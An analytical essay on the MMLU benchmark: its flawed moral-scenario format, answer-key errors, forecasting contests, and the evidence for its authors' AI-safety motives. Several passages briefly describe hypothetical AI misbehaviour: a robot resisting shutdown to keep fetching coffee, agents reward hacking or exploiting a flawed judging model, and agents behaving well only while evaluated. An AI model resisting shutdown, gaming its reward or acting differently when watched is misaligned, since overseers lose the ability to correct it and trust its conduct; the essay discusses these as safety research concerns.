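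Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have replied to Shah directly, but they had anticipated part of his objection. In the ETHICS paper, they cited the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. They also presented the dataset as a way to measure ethical knowledge in models, not to instill it.

They did suggest how this knowledge could affect behaviour. Developers could use a model that predicts human moral judgements to steer a chatbot away from repugnant replies, or eventually to restrain an agent while it learns by trial and error. They hoped that a robust model of human values would one day protect against reward hacking, in which a system satisfies a goal only superficially, as in the story of King Midas. It might also protect against unintended goals, such as a coffee-fetching robot stopping people from switching it off so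 that it can still fetch the coffee.

This is a partial answer to Shah. If a separate model judges the agent's actions during training, the agent doesn't have to care about morality at the start, because the training penalises it for actions that people would condemn. But the judging model has to be very reliable, and the one Hendrycks and colleagues examined was not. Their version of RoBERTa rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than the narrator getting into a severe car accident. An agent trained on this model's ratings could earn rewards by exploiting such errors. The proposal also doesn't address an agent that behaves well only while it is being judged.

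Hendrycks later wrote in *Machine Ethics*, a set of slides for his course on machine learning safety, that systems need to "understand and abide by ethical considerations", but MMLU tests only whether they understand them.

### Did the low scores show moral ignorance?

It is also doubtful that the 2020 scores on Moral Scenarios measured moral understanding. Each question pairs two scenes, so the model has to judge both and then find the letter that matches its pair of verdicts, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". The version quoted in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) also specifies "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", so the model has to predict how a particular society would judge the scenes.

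The ETHICS paper contains evidence that GPT-3 could judge such scenes better than MMLU suggested. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, where each question has one scene, GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the ordinary test and 66.0% on the hard one. A model that judges each scene correctly 66% of the time, with independent errors, should get both scenes in a pair right about 44% of the time (0.66² ≈ 0.44). But in the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues described accuracy on morality as near random, about 25%. The comparison is rough because the commonsense part also includes long stories from Reddit, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the question format caused a good part of GPT-3's difficulty.

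Hendrycks and colleagues noted in an appendix caption that the format of Moral Scenarios "hinders UnifiedQA performance substantially". In the main text, however, they took the low scores as evidence that models were bad at predicting human disapproval.

Morris (2023), in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures*, tested the format by splitting each pair into two yes-or-no questions, and accuracy improved by 37%. Some of this improvement is due to chance, because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but only a quarter of the pairs.

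In a smaller but more informative follow-up, Morris kept both scenes in one question but had the models answer with short statements about each scene instead of choosing a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single scenes, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, recovered 63% of the difference. The set of options was therefore a bigger obstacle than having to consider two scenes at once. Morris cautioned that the sample was small.

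The scores also poorly predicted which models judged best. Among models with 13 billion parameters, those that scored higher on the original questions did slightly worse on single scenes. For example, Firefly-Ziya-13B scored below chance on the original questions but narrowly beat the top scorer on single scenes.

In the discussion under the post, Morris agreed that the difference seemed to disappear with GPT-4. But *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) reports that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, which usually helps in mathematics, lowered its accuracy on Moral Scenarios.

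Wrong answer keys are another possible explanation for low scores. Fourteen experts working with Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. The share varies a lot between subjects:

| Subject | Sound questions out of 100 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisprudence | 99 | Unclear options (1) |
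| Moral Scenarios | 97 | Unclear question (3) |
| Moral Disputes | 96 | Unclear question (3) |
| International Law | 95 | More than one right answer (3) |
| Professional Law | 82 | More than one right answer (11) |
| College Chemistry | 75 | Wrong answer in the key (21) |

The experts found no wrong answer keys in their sample from Moral Scenarios, so wrong keys can't explain the low scores there. Professional Law has more problems. Its questions assume US law but often don't specify the jurisdiction, and legal principles are open to interpretation, so more than one option can be defensible. Still, these faults don't seem to have lowered scores much. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 75% to 77%, and GPT-4's fell from 73% to 68%. With only 82 sound questions, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

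Models did about as well on the faulty law questions as on the sound ones, or even better, which Gema and colleagues suggested might be a sign of memorisation. A model could match a wrong answer key only by luck or by having seen it, but just two of the 18 faulty law questions had a wrong key. Most had several right answers, and a model could pick the expected one without having memorised anything.

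GPT-3's score of 26% in College Chemistry, its weakest subject, is too low to be explained by errors in the answer key. About a fifth of the listed answers are wrong, but a model that could answer half the questions correctly would still have earned 37 or 38 marks out of 100 from the 75 sound questions alone.

The case for a weakness in law is therefore fairly strong, but the case for one in morality rested partly on an awkward question format. This weakens the argument but casts much less doubt on the motive, because Hendrycks and colleagues could have been sincerely worried by a misleading score.

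### How recent models do

By 2024 the best models scored far above chance on law and morality. o1 scored 92.3% overall. The five law and moral subjects contain about a fifth of the questions, so even if all of o1's mistakes had been in those subjects, it would have scored about 64% on them.

Most of the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from related tests. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 400 scenarios from Moral Stories, a dataset of short everyday stories, but only 67.4% on 400 from ETHICS. Guessing gives 50% on both. A Llama model and a Qwen model scored 58.4% and 59.9% on ETHICS.

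GPT-5's ETHICS score looks surprisingly low. The three models seem more likely to have read the questions differently from the people who labelled them than to have trouble telling right from wrong. In the virtue ethics questions, which ask about character traits, the same one of the two answers is correct 88.3% of the time, and a program that always gave this answer would have beaten all three models.

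A model can also score highly with shallow judgement. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. In one, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average rating of 2.56, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave it 3.7. In the changed version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The human average fell to −0.32, while the model's rating rose slightly, to 3.81. A model like this could do well on familiar scenarios by recognising the usual wording.

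Short scenarios also don't test whether a model can notice which facts matter morally, which is often the hardest part of judging a real situation. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that people can rate models' moral answers above those of the general public, but points out that whoever writes a scenario has already picked out the morally relevant facts. This objection applies especially to Moral Scenarios, whose scenes are usually a sentence or two long.

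MoReBench, a newer benchmark, is meant to distinguish harmless answers from good reasoning. According to Scale Labs, models met over 80% of its criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those for weighing competing moral considerations. This is almost the opposite of the problem Shah had worried about, that models would understand human norms but not act on them.

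## Was helping people forecast AI progress one of the original aims?

The 2020 paper doesn't give forecasting as a purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", meaning that models would take longer to saturate it than they had GLUE and SuperGLUE. They hoped it would help researchers find and track shortcomings and see more clearly what the best current models could do. The first version, from September 2020, has the same sentence about the goalpost, and its description of the test mentions forecasting only as a topic in Econometrics.

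A goalpost shows how far models still have to go. A forecast also needs a date, and the paper offers none.

### The doubt about scaling

The authors came closest to a prediction when they questioned whether larger models would solve the test. A model with several trillion parameters would be tremendously expensive, and they thought developers might also run out of text, especially on specialised subjects. They cited a rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that a model ten times as large needs five times the data. GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion tokens, so by that rule a model ten times its size would need about 1.5 trillion.

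Eighteen months later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that large models needed even more text than that. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted completely. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can make the model larger only by training it on less text. For a given *C*, the loss is lowest when *N* is proportional to *C*^*a* and *D* is proportional to *C*^(1−*a*), where *a* = β/(α + β).

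If α and β are about equal, *a* is about one half, and size and text should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan's group had estimated 0.73, which favours larger models. (The fivefold rule came from a separate part of Kaplan's work, on how much text a larger model needs to avoid overfitting.) Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's use of a single training schedule for every model, which understated how well shorter training runs could do. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much text.

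DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla. It used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and Chinchilla used less than twice as much computation as GPT-3, according to the formula *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is computation, *N* is parameters and *D* is training tokens.

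Hendrycks and colleagues were right that text mattered, and if anything they understated how much. But developers in 2020 were nowhere near running out of it, and they could make large gains without multi-trillion-parameter models. The worry about specialised subjects was mostly unfounded too, since Chinchilla passed 90% in International Law and US Foreign Policy. It did worse than Gopher in only four subjects, although one was Moral Scenarios. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still the usual reference point, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and developers now train small models on far more text than that because they are cheap to run.

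### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's two senior authors, launched a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Four students designed its six questions, including Collin Burns and Dan Hendrycks, who had also co-written MMLU. Two questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. For each of the other four, forecasters predicted the highest score that any model would reach on a particular benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One of these benchmarks was MMLU, and another was MATH, the set of competition problems that Hendrycks's group built after MMLU.

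Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000. The amount paid out each year rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Steinhardt later said that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts by paying Hypermind directly. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a $147,180 contract, awarded in March 2021 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. This is probably the funding he meant.

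Hypermind paid forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the question is whether any model will pass 60% on MMLU, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 70%. If the penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), answering 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Answering 100% has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so she gains by exaggerating.

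Squaring the distance removes this incentive. An answer of 100% still receives an average penalty of 0.30, but an honest 70% now receives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible. The contestants on Hypermind gave a probability distribution over all possible scores instead of a single probability, but the same principle applies.

These were the average forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

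| Benchmark | What the model does | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | Solves competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifies small images that an attacker has subtly altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognises actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MMLU forecast was out of date within four months. *Scaling Language Models*, the December 2021 paper that introduced Gopher, noted that the model's score of 60.0% already exceeded what forecasters expected for June 2022. Chinchilla then passed the forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, and Hoffmann and colleagues printed both forecasts beside its score. The forecasts came from a contest that a funder had supported out of concern about AI risk, and they gave a leading developer a way to show how fast it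 was progressing.

MATH was a much bigger surprise. The best score when the forecasters started was 6.9%, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for models. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on the day the question closed. Its size was part of the reason, but it had also trained on a large amount of extra mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning. Taking the most common answer from many attempts added almost 17 points.

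The results for MMLU and MATH both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If the intervals had been accurate and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, since MMLU and MATH both depended on progress in language models, so the two misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they appear.

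Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and the average contestant could expect only about $80 per benchmark over four years. But these problems don't explain the MATH result. Steinhardt had separately paid a group of forecasters with a good record on AI about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. *Personal forecasting retrospective* describes missing badly on two Hypermind questions and still finishing 70th out of 146, slightly above average.

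Steinhardt had also been surprised. When the forecasts came in, he thought reaching the predicted score of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 would mean very fast progress. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have forecast less accurately than the contestants, but he had no recorded predictions from the researchers to check.

### Capabilities and robustness

Models improved faster than forecasters expected on the three benchmarks that measured capabilities. They improved more slowly than expected on the altered images, which tested robustness, which Steinhardt regarded as a safety property. He found this somewhat worrying and hoped that more work on safety and alignment would help safety keep up with capabilities.

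The evidence on robustness is weak. It comes from one benchmark of small images, and the result was only 3.8 points below the forecast, within the range forecasters considered plausible. The forecast may just have been a little high. The other half of his conclusion, that language models were improving faster than informed people expected, has much better support.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to raise scores on MMLU's law and morality questions for the sake of safety. Two years later, Steinhardt took a fast rise in the overall score as a sign that capabilities were getting ahead of safety. Both views can be right, since about four-fifths of the questions have nothing to do with law or morality. But someone who held only the 2020 view would have had little reason to commission forecasts of the overall score.

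### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023. He spent an hour with his research group listing relevant facts and making estimates, and he thanked Burns and others for most of the considerations. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* explains his reasoning for the MMLU forecast.

Chinchilla had the highest overall score, 67.5%, but on the 19 STEM subjects it scored only 54.9%, while Minerva scored 75.0%. A model that matched Minerva on STEM and Chinchilla on the other subjects would gain about (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, reaching 74.2%. Smaller improvements might add another five. Alternatively, the best score had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and a year at three-quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points to the 74.2%, giving 85%. Steinhardt leaned towards a median of 83%.

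He then allowed for the chance that nobody would publish a better language model. By his count, developers had published about 1.7 leading models a year since 2019. If releases arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−1.7), or about 18%. This brought his median down to 82%.

The actual result was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, this was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MMLU, and the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had made very similar forecasts at the time, though slightly more optimistic about progress. The later median of 86.6% on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* presumably reflects GPT-4's published score.

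Hypermind's contestants again forecast MMLU badly, though they did better on MATH. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that a combination of two existing models would have reached, and the result was far outside their range.

One of the Hypermind contestants declined to forecast MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the model's release. Predictions about benchmarks are more prone to this problem than most predictions about world events, since a few employees and testers may already know the answer.

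The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought MMLU into a much larger exercise. Its 169 participants made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

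| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants in the XPT had forecast MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, so nobody could compare them directly with the others on 2023. Steinhardt still ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He was evaluating his own forecasting, and his record consisted of two predictions.

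A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy cited the analysis in a review of Metaculus's record.

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected. Doing well on short-term questions, such as how models would score on tests like MMLU, therefore didn't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust.

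### Was forecasting an aim in 2020?

The authors could have built MMLU with forecasting in mind and not mentioned it, or they could have thought of this use later. The timing fits either explanation. The contract with Hypermind dates from March 2021, six months after the first version of the paper and only two months after the final one. Somebody must have proposed the contest before then, possibly while the authors were still revising. Others were interested in forecasting AI too. Metaculus began *Forecasting AI Progress*, a tournament with $50,000 in prizes, in December 2020.

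Steinhardt also had a reason for wanting such forecasts. In *Measuring and Forecasting Risks from AI*, he argued that few people want to build harmful AI, but that nobody yet knows how large the risks are or what form they will take. He thought measuring them would make it easier to persuade people to spend money and effort on reducing them. He also helped write the section on this subject in Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, which abergal posted in October 2021 as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. If he already believed this in the summer of 2020, a broad test with plenty of room for improvement would have suited him. But he made these statements a year later, and he was one of seven authors.

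However, Hendrycks and colleagues were open about their other purposes in the paper. They wrote about aligning future systems with human values, which many of their peers would have found stranger than forecasting test scores, so it is hard to see why they would have kept quiet about the less controversial aim. Hendrycks also doesn't mention forecasting in his 2024 account of how the test arose.

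The contest is weak evidence of what MMLU was for. Half of the contest's benchmark questions used image and video datasets that other researchers had built for their own purposes, so the organisers were evidently willing to use whatever tests were available. MMLU would also have been an awkward choice for forecasting in September 2020, because most models still scored near chance and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

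Forecasting was more likely a use the group found within about six months. It was close to their existing aim of tracking progress over several years, and a single percentage that most language model developers would report was convenient for a forecasting contest. Steinhardt may have seen this earlier than his co-authors, but nothing they wrote in 2020 shows it.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have since moved on to harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests, none of them MMLU. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.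 The respondents were hardly typical, since three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Funders still pay for this work to prepare for danger. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a $1,071,000 grant, about seven times the Hypermind contract, for experts to predict harmful capabilities as well as benchmark results. Metaculus now runs tournaments that include AI forecasters. Its peer scores compare each participant's accuracy with that of others on the same questions. As of May 2026, its best human forecasters were still ahead of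 the individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

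## How strong is the evidence that the authors were motivated by AI safety?

By 2020, two of MMLU's seven authors, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, had a public record of work on AI safety, so safety probably had something to do with the test. But researchers who care about safety also do work unrelated to it, and most of the evidence concerns the authors in general rather than their reasons for this project.

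### The fellowship

Hendrycks and colleagues disclosed three sources of funding. Two supported Hendrycks personally: the Open Philanthropy fellowship and a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research. They credited only the third, an NSF Frontier Award, with supporting the research itself.

Open Philanthropy made the award in May 2020, four months before MMLU came out, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. It chose ten doctoral students from more than 380 applicants and set aside about $2.3 million for them over five years. It looked for strong academic records and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. Hendrycks must have persuaded the selectors by then that he had this interest.

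However, the fellowship let him choose his own projects. Open Philanthropy said fellows had "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. Some of the other nine fellows worked on subjects with no obvious connection to safety: Dami Choi was trying to make neural networks train faster, and Cody Coleman was measuring the performance of hardware and software and looking for cheaper ways to train models. The fellowship could therefore also have supported a benchmark built purely to measure language models.

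Open Philanthropy's description of Hendrycks's research is better evidence of his motives than the money it gave. Open Philanthropy wrote that he aimed to "disentangle and concretize the components necessary for safe AI", which led him to study how models perform in unforeseen situations and to construct tasks that measure a model's alignment with human values. The goal of measuring alignment describes the ETHICS dataset well and fits the law and morality questions in MMLU, but it fits the questions on marketing, virology and abstract algebra much less well. Applicants also tend to describe their work in terms that a funder will like, although here the description matches what he had been publishing.

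### The people thanked, and where the paper was filed

Hendrycks and colleagues thanked Oyvind Tafjord, Jan Leike, David Krueger, Alex Tamkin, Girish Sastry and Henry Zhu for comments on the paper. At least three of the six had worked on AI safety. Leike, then at DeepMind, studied how to train AI systems from human feedback so that they do what people want. Earlier in 2020, Krueger and Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote ETHICS, had written a long research agenda on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sastry had co-written a 2017 paper in which a person watches an AI agent learn and blocks its dangerous actions.

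A team with no interest in safety would probably not have sent its draft to Leike and Krueger. But Sastry co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and Tafjord helped build UnifiedQA, so the team had also consulted people behind both of the models it mainly tested. Tamkin belonged to Stanford's language processing group and to Hendrycks's class of fellows, whom Open Philanthropy encouraged to share ideas. Anyone writing a careful paper about language models might have asked these three for comments. Nobody has published what the six commenters said about the draft, and commenters don't choose a paper's aims, so the list mainly shows which researchers the team knew and trusted.

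The authors also filed the paper under "Computers and Society" on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. GLUE and SuperGLUE are under "Computation and Language", the usual category for a language benchmark. Hendrycks later used "Computers and Society" for papers on catastrophic risks from AI, including one from 2023 that argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans.

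However, the category is the weakest evidence for a safety motive. "Computers and Society" also covers law and education, so a test made of bar exam and school questions could belong there on its subject matter alone. The team had also filed ETHICS in that category a month earlier and may have repeated the choice.

### An ordinary measurement paper, for the most part

The MMLU paper doesn't discuss existential risk. Its argument about law, morality and alignment takes up a few sentences, and nearly everything else is about what models know, how to test them and where they fail.

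Hendrycks and colleagues' reasons for including particular subjects are also mostly about measurement. They called Security Studies, which covers terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, important but "more esoteric", and included it to test the boundaries of what models pick up in pretraining. They didn't give catastrophic misuse of AI as the reason, though someone worried about it might have wanted to know how much a model had learned about these topics. They thought psychology might help a model understand people, and that statistics about poverty might help it form an accurate picture of the world.

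*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* proposed one future benchmark, a "Turk Test" made of jobs from Amazon Mechanical Turk, so that models would have to deal with images and unfamiliar formats. This proposal also gives little sign of a safety motive, since the test would have measured ability more broadly, with no special attention to values or danger.

Career advancement is another possible motive. Researchers who build a benchmark that others adopt collect citations for years, and Hendrycks, a second-year doctoral student in the spring of 2020, already knew this from experience. SCAI lists an earlier benchmark of his, ImageNet-C, which tests whether image classifiers still work when pictures are blurred or otherwise degraded. None of the authors has said that their careers influenced them, though few academics would say so if they had.

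Career ambition could explain almost any paper. It could explain the decision to build a large, difficult benchmark in 2020, but not the request that researchers concentrate on law and morality, which probably brought few extra citations. Ambition and concern for safety are also compatible, since a researcher who wants influence in order to make AI safer has the same reason to build a popular benchmark as one who just wants influence.

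### How Hendrycks came to safety work

Public reports trace Hendrycks's interest in AI risk to his undergraduate years at the University of Chicago. They say he had been influenced since his first year by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also took part in a programme run by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice and recommends work on AI risk. He has named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an influence. He has since told journalists that he isn't an effective altruist, but this makes little difference to the question of his motives, because people can worry about AI without joining a movement.

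Hendrycks described his move into safety research in a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. His first paper, written during a 2016 internship, introduced GELU, an activation function (a simple mathematical operation that a neural network applies to the signals passing through it) still used in many large models. He said he had wanted to finish one paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could learn to do capabilities work. He said he then turned to safety and had focused on it "ever since".

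If he remembers correctly, he had already decided to work on safety when he wrote his first paper. His publications fit this. GELU appeared in June 2016, and by October he and Kevin Gimpel had published a method for detecting when a classifier is probably wrong or has been given an input unlike its training data. That paper is the earliest entry on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* page. The page lists ten more of his papers from before MMLU. Nine are about robustness (whether a model keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions) or detecting anomalies, and the tenth is ETHICS.

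Work on robustness is a fairly ambiguous sign of concern about extinction, because makers of self-driving cars want robust systems too. But Hendrycks made a much more direct statement around the end of 2020, a few months after MMLU's release. A reviewer of that year's safety research had found few relevant publications among Open Philanthropy's 2018 fellows. Hendrycks, who belonged to a later class, replied that safety had motivated the dozen or so papers he had worked on since his first. He said the work aimed to reduce the risk of accidents on the assumption that powerful AI might arrive very soon.

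Taken literally, his statement covers MMLU, and it is the best evidence of his motives from anywhere near the time. However, he named no papers, and we can't tell from the count whether he was thinking of MMLU. The CAIS page has eleven papers up to August 2020, so MMLU would make twelve, but the page leaves out some of his other early work. He was also defending himself to people who cared about safety, so he had a reason to present everything he had done as safety research.

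In the same reply he said his current areas were robustness, machine ethics and forecasting, but he didn't connect forecasting with MMLU. So he was working on forecasting by about the turn of the year, a few months before the Hypermind contract.

### Steinhardt and the other five

Steinhardt's record on AI safety is longer than Hendrycks's and doesn't depend on anything Hendrycks said. In 2015 he published an essay on long-term and short-term challenges to making AI systems safe. The next year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid side effects, or cover a mess so that it can no longer see any. The other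 three problems were supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, letting it explore safely, and making it behave sensibly in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

In 2019 Steinhardt wrote an overview of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The overview included ways to find failures before they do damage. Hendrycks said in his reply in late 2020 that several of his papers took up problems from these two documents, so Steinhardt's views probably shaped his student's choice of projects. A test that exposes a model's blind spots fits the overview reasonably well. But Steinhardt supervised MMLU rather than leading it, and he hasn't published an account of what he wanted from it.

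Much less is known about the other five authors. The table uses CAIS's research page, which lists many of Hendrycks's papers from before CAIS existed.

| Author of MMLU | Also wrote ETHICS | Other papers on the page from before MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Yes | 10 |
| Collin Burns | Yes | 0 |
| Steven Basart | Yes | 3 |
| Andy Zou | No | 1 |
| Mantas Mazeika | No | 4 |
| Dawn Song | Yes | 5 |
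| Jacob Steinhardt | Yes | 3 |

Hendrycks is the first author of all these papers, so they show that his co-authors were willing to work on his subjects but reveal little about why. Zou's single paper is from 2019, and he may have joined it in a later revision. Burns shared first authorship of ETHICS with Hendrycks, which suggests a real interest in teaching or testing human values. Song specializes in computer security and had helped show that a few stickers can make an image classifier misread a stop sign. People can take that danger seriously without having any view about human extinction.

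What Basart, Mazeika and Zou did after 2020 is better evidence of their interest in AI safety than anything they had written by then, but it can't show what they wanted in the summer of 2020. They may have shared Hendrycks's concerns from the start or acquired them by working with him. They may also have joined MMLU because it was an interesting project that needed people to collect questions.

### Why doesn't the paper mention existential risk?

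If Hendrycks was worried about extinction, he had some reason for not mentioning it in the MMLU paper. He has given a reason for a different paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which presented a research agenda for making machine learning safe. In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that much of the academic audience for that paper "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then went through many of the same problems again and explained how each one bears on existential risk.

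Hendrycks was already giving this explanation in 2021. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter issue *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, he wrote that the 2021 paper was meant to make the case for safety to the wider machine learning community. In accompanying comments, he said that he and his co-authors had avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He said they had kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them or written "permanent catastrophe".

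He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought that research concerned only with AGI would never attract that many. He preferred to win people over "with interesting problems" instead of philosophical arguments, and he wanted safety work to bring prestige.

Some of this probably applied a year earlier too. The audience was much the same, and academics are unlikely to have been more open to talk of extinction in 2020 than in 2021. Steinhardt, one of MMLU's two senior authors, also helped write safety papers that played down existential risk both before and after 2020. The earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion too speculative.

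But these papers left out only the most extreme version of the concern. Both have "safety" in the title, so their purpose was clear to any reader. To explain MMLU in the same way, we would have to suppose that the authors kept quiet about safety being the main purpose of the whole test, while openly arguing that its law and morality questions mattered for alignment. ETHICS, which they had just written for the same audience, discusses systems that resist being switched off, so they evidently didn't think alignment would drive readers away.

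Another of Hendrycks's comments on the 2021 paper makes the comparison even harder. He wrote that he had been collecting ideas for it for five years, but that a version from the previous autumn would have been "far more confused" because he had needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself. MMLU came out that autumn. He was certainly concerned about safety by then, but he may not yet have had a clear account of how a broad knowledge test for language models would reduce existential risk, in which case he had little to withhold.

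Even the finished agenda had no obvious place for such a test. In his comments, Hendrycks explained how each of twelve problems relates to existential risk, and measuring general knowledge isn't among them. One of the problems, learning human values, overlaps with MMLU's moral questions. A broad exam could also help a little with another, detecting abilities that a model has acquired without anyone planning it.

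The paper's omission of existential risk is weaker evidence against a safety motive if authors with that motive usually avoid the subject. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that safety was an important motive, and that 99% of papers without such a motive don't mention existential risk. If half of the papers with a safety motive would mention it, the omission should lower the estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. If only a tenth would, because their authors feared putting readers off, the estimate should fall only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%.

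The exact numbers are invented, but the 2022 remark is a reason to prefer something like the second case, in which the silence about existential risk is only a weak objection. The silence still can't raise the estimate above 50%, because papers without a safety motive don't mention existential risk either. If silence were evidence of a safety motive, almost any machine learning paper could count as a disguised safety paper.

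### How far to trust the 2024 interview

The interview on The Cognitive Revolution is the only detailed account of MMLU's origins by someone who was there. Hendrycks gave it four years later, when he was running CAIS and had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Someone in that position might remember his earlier work as more concerned with safety than it was.

His account is some evidence against a safety motive. Although it starts with ETHICS, he explained the broad exam in terms of measurement and didn't say he built it to reduce any risk.

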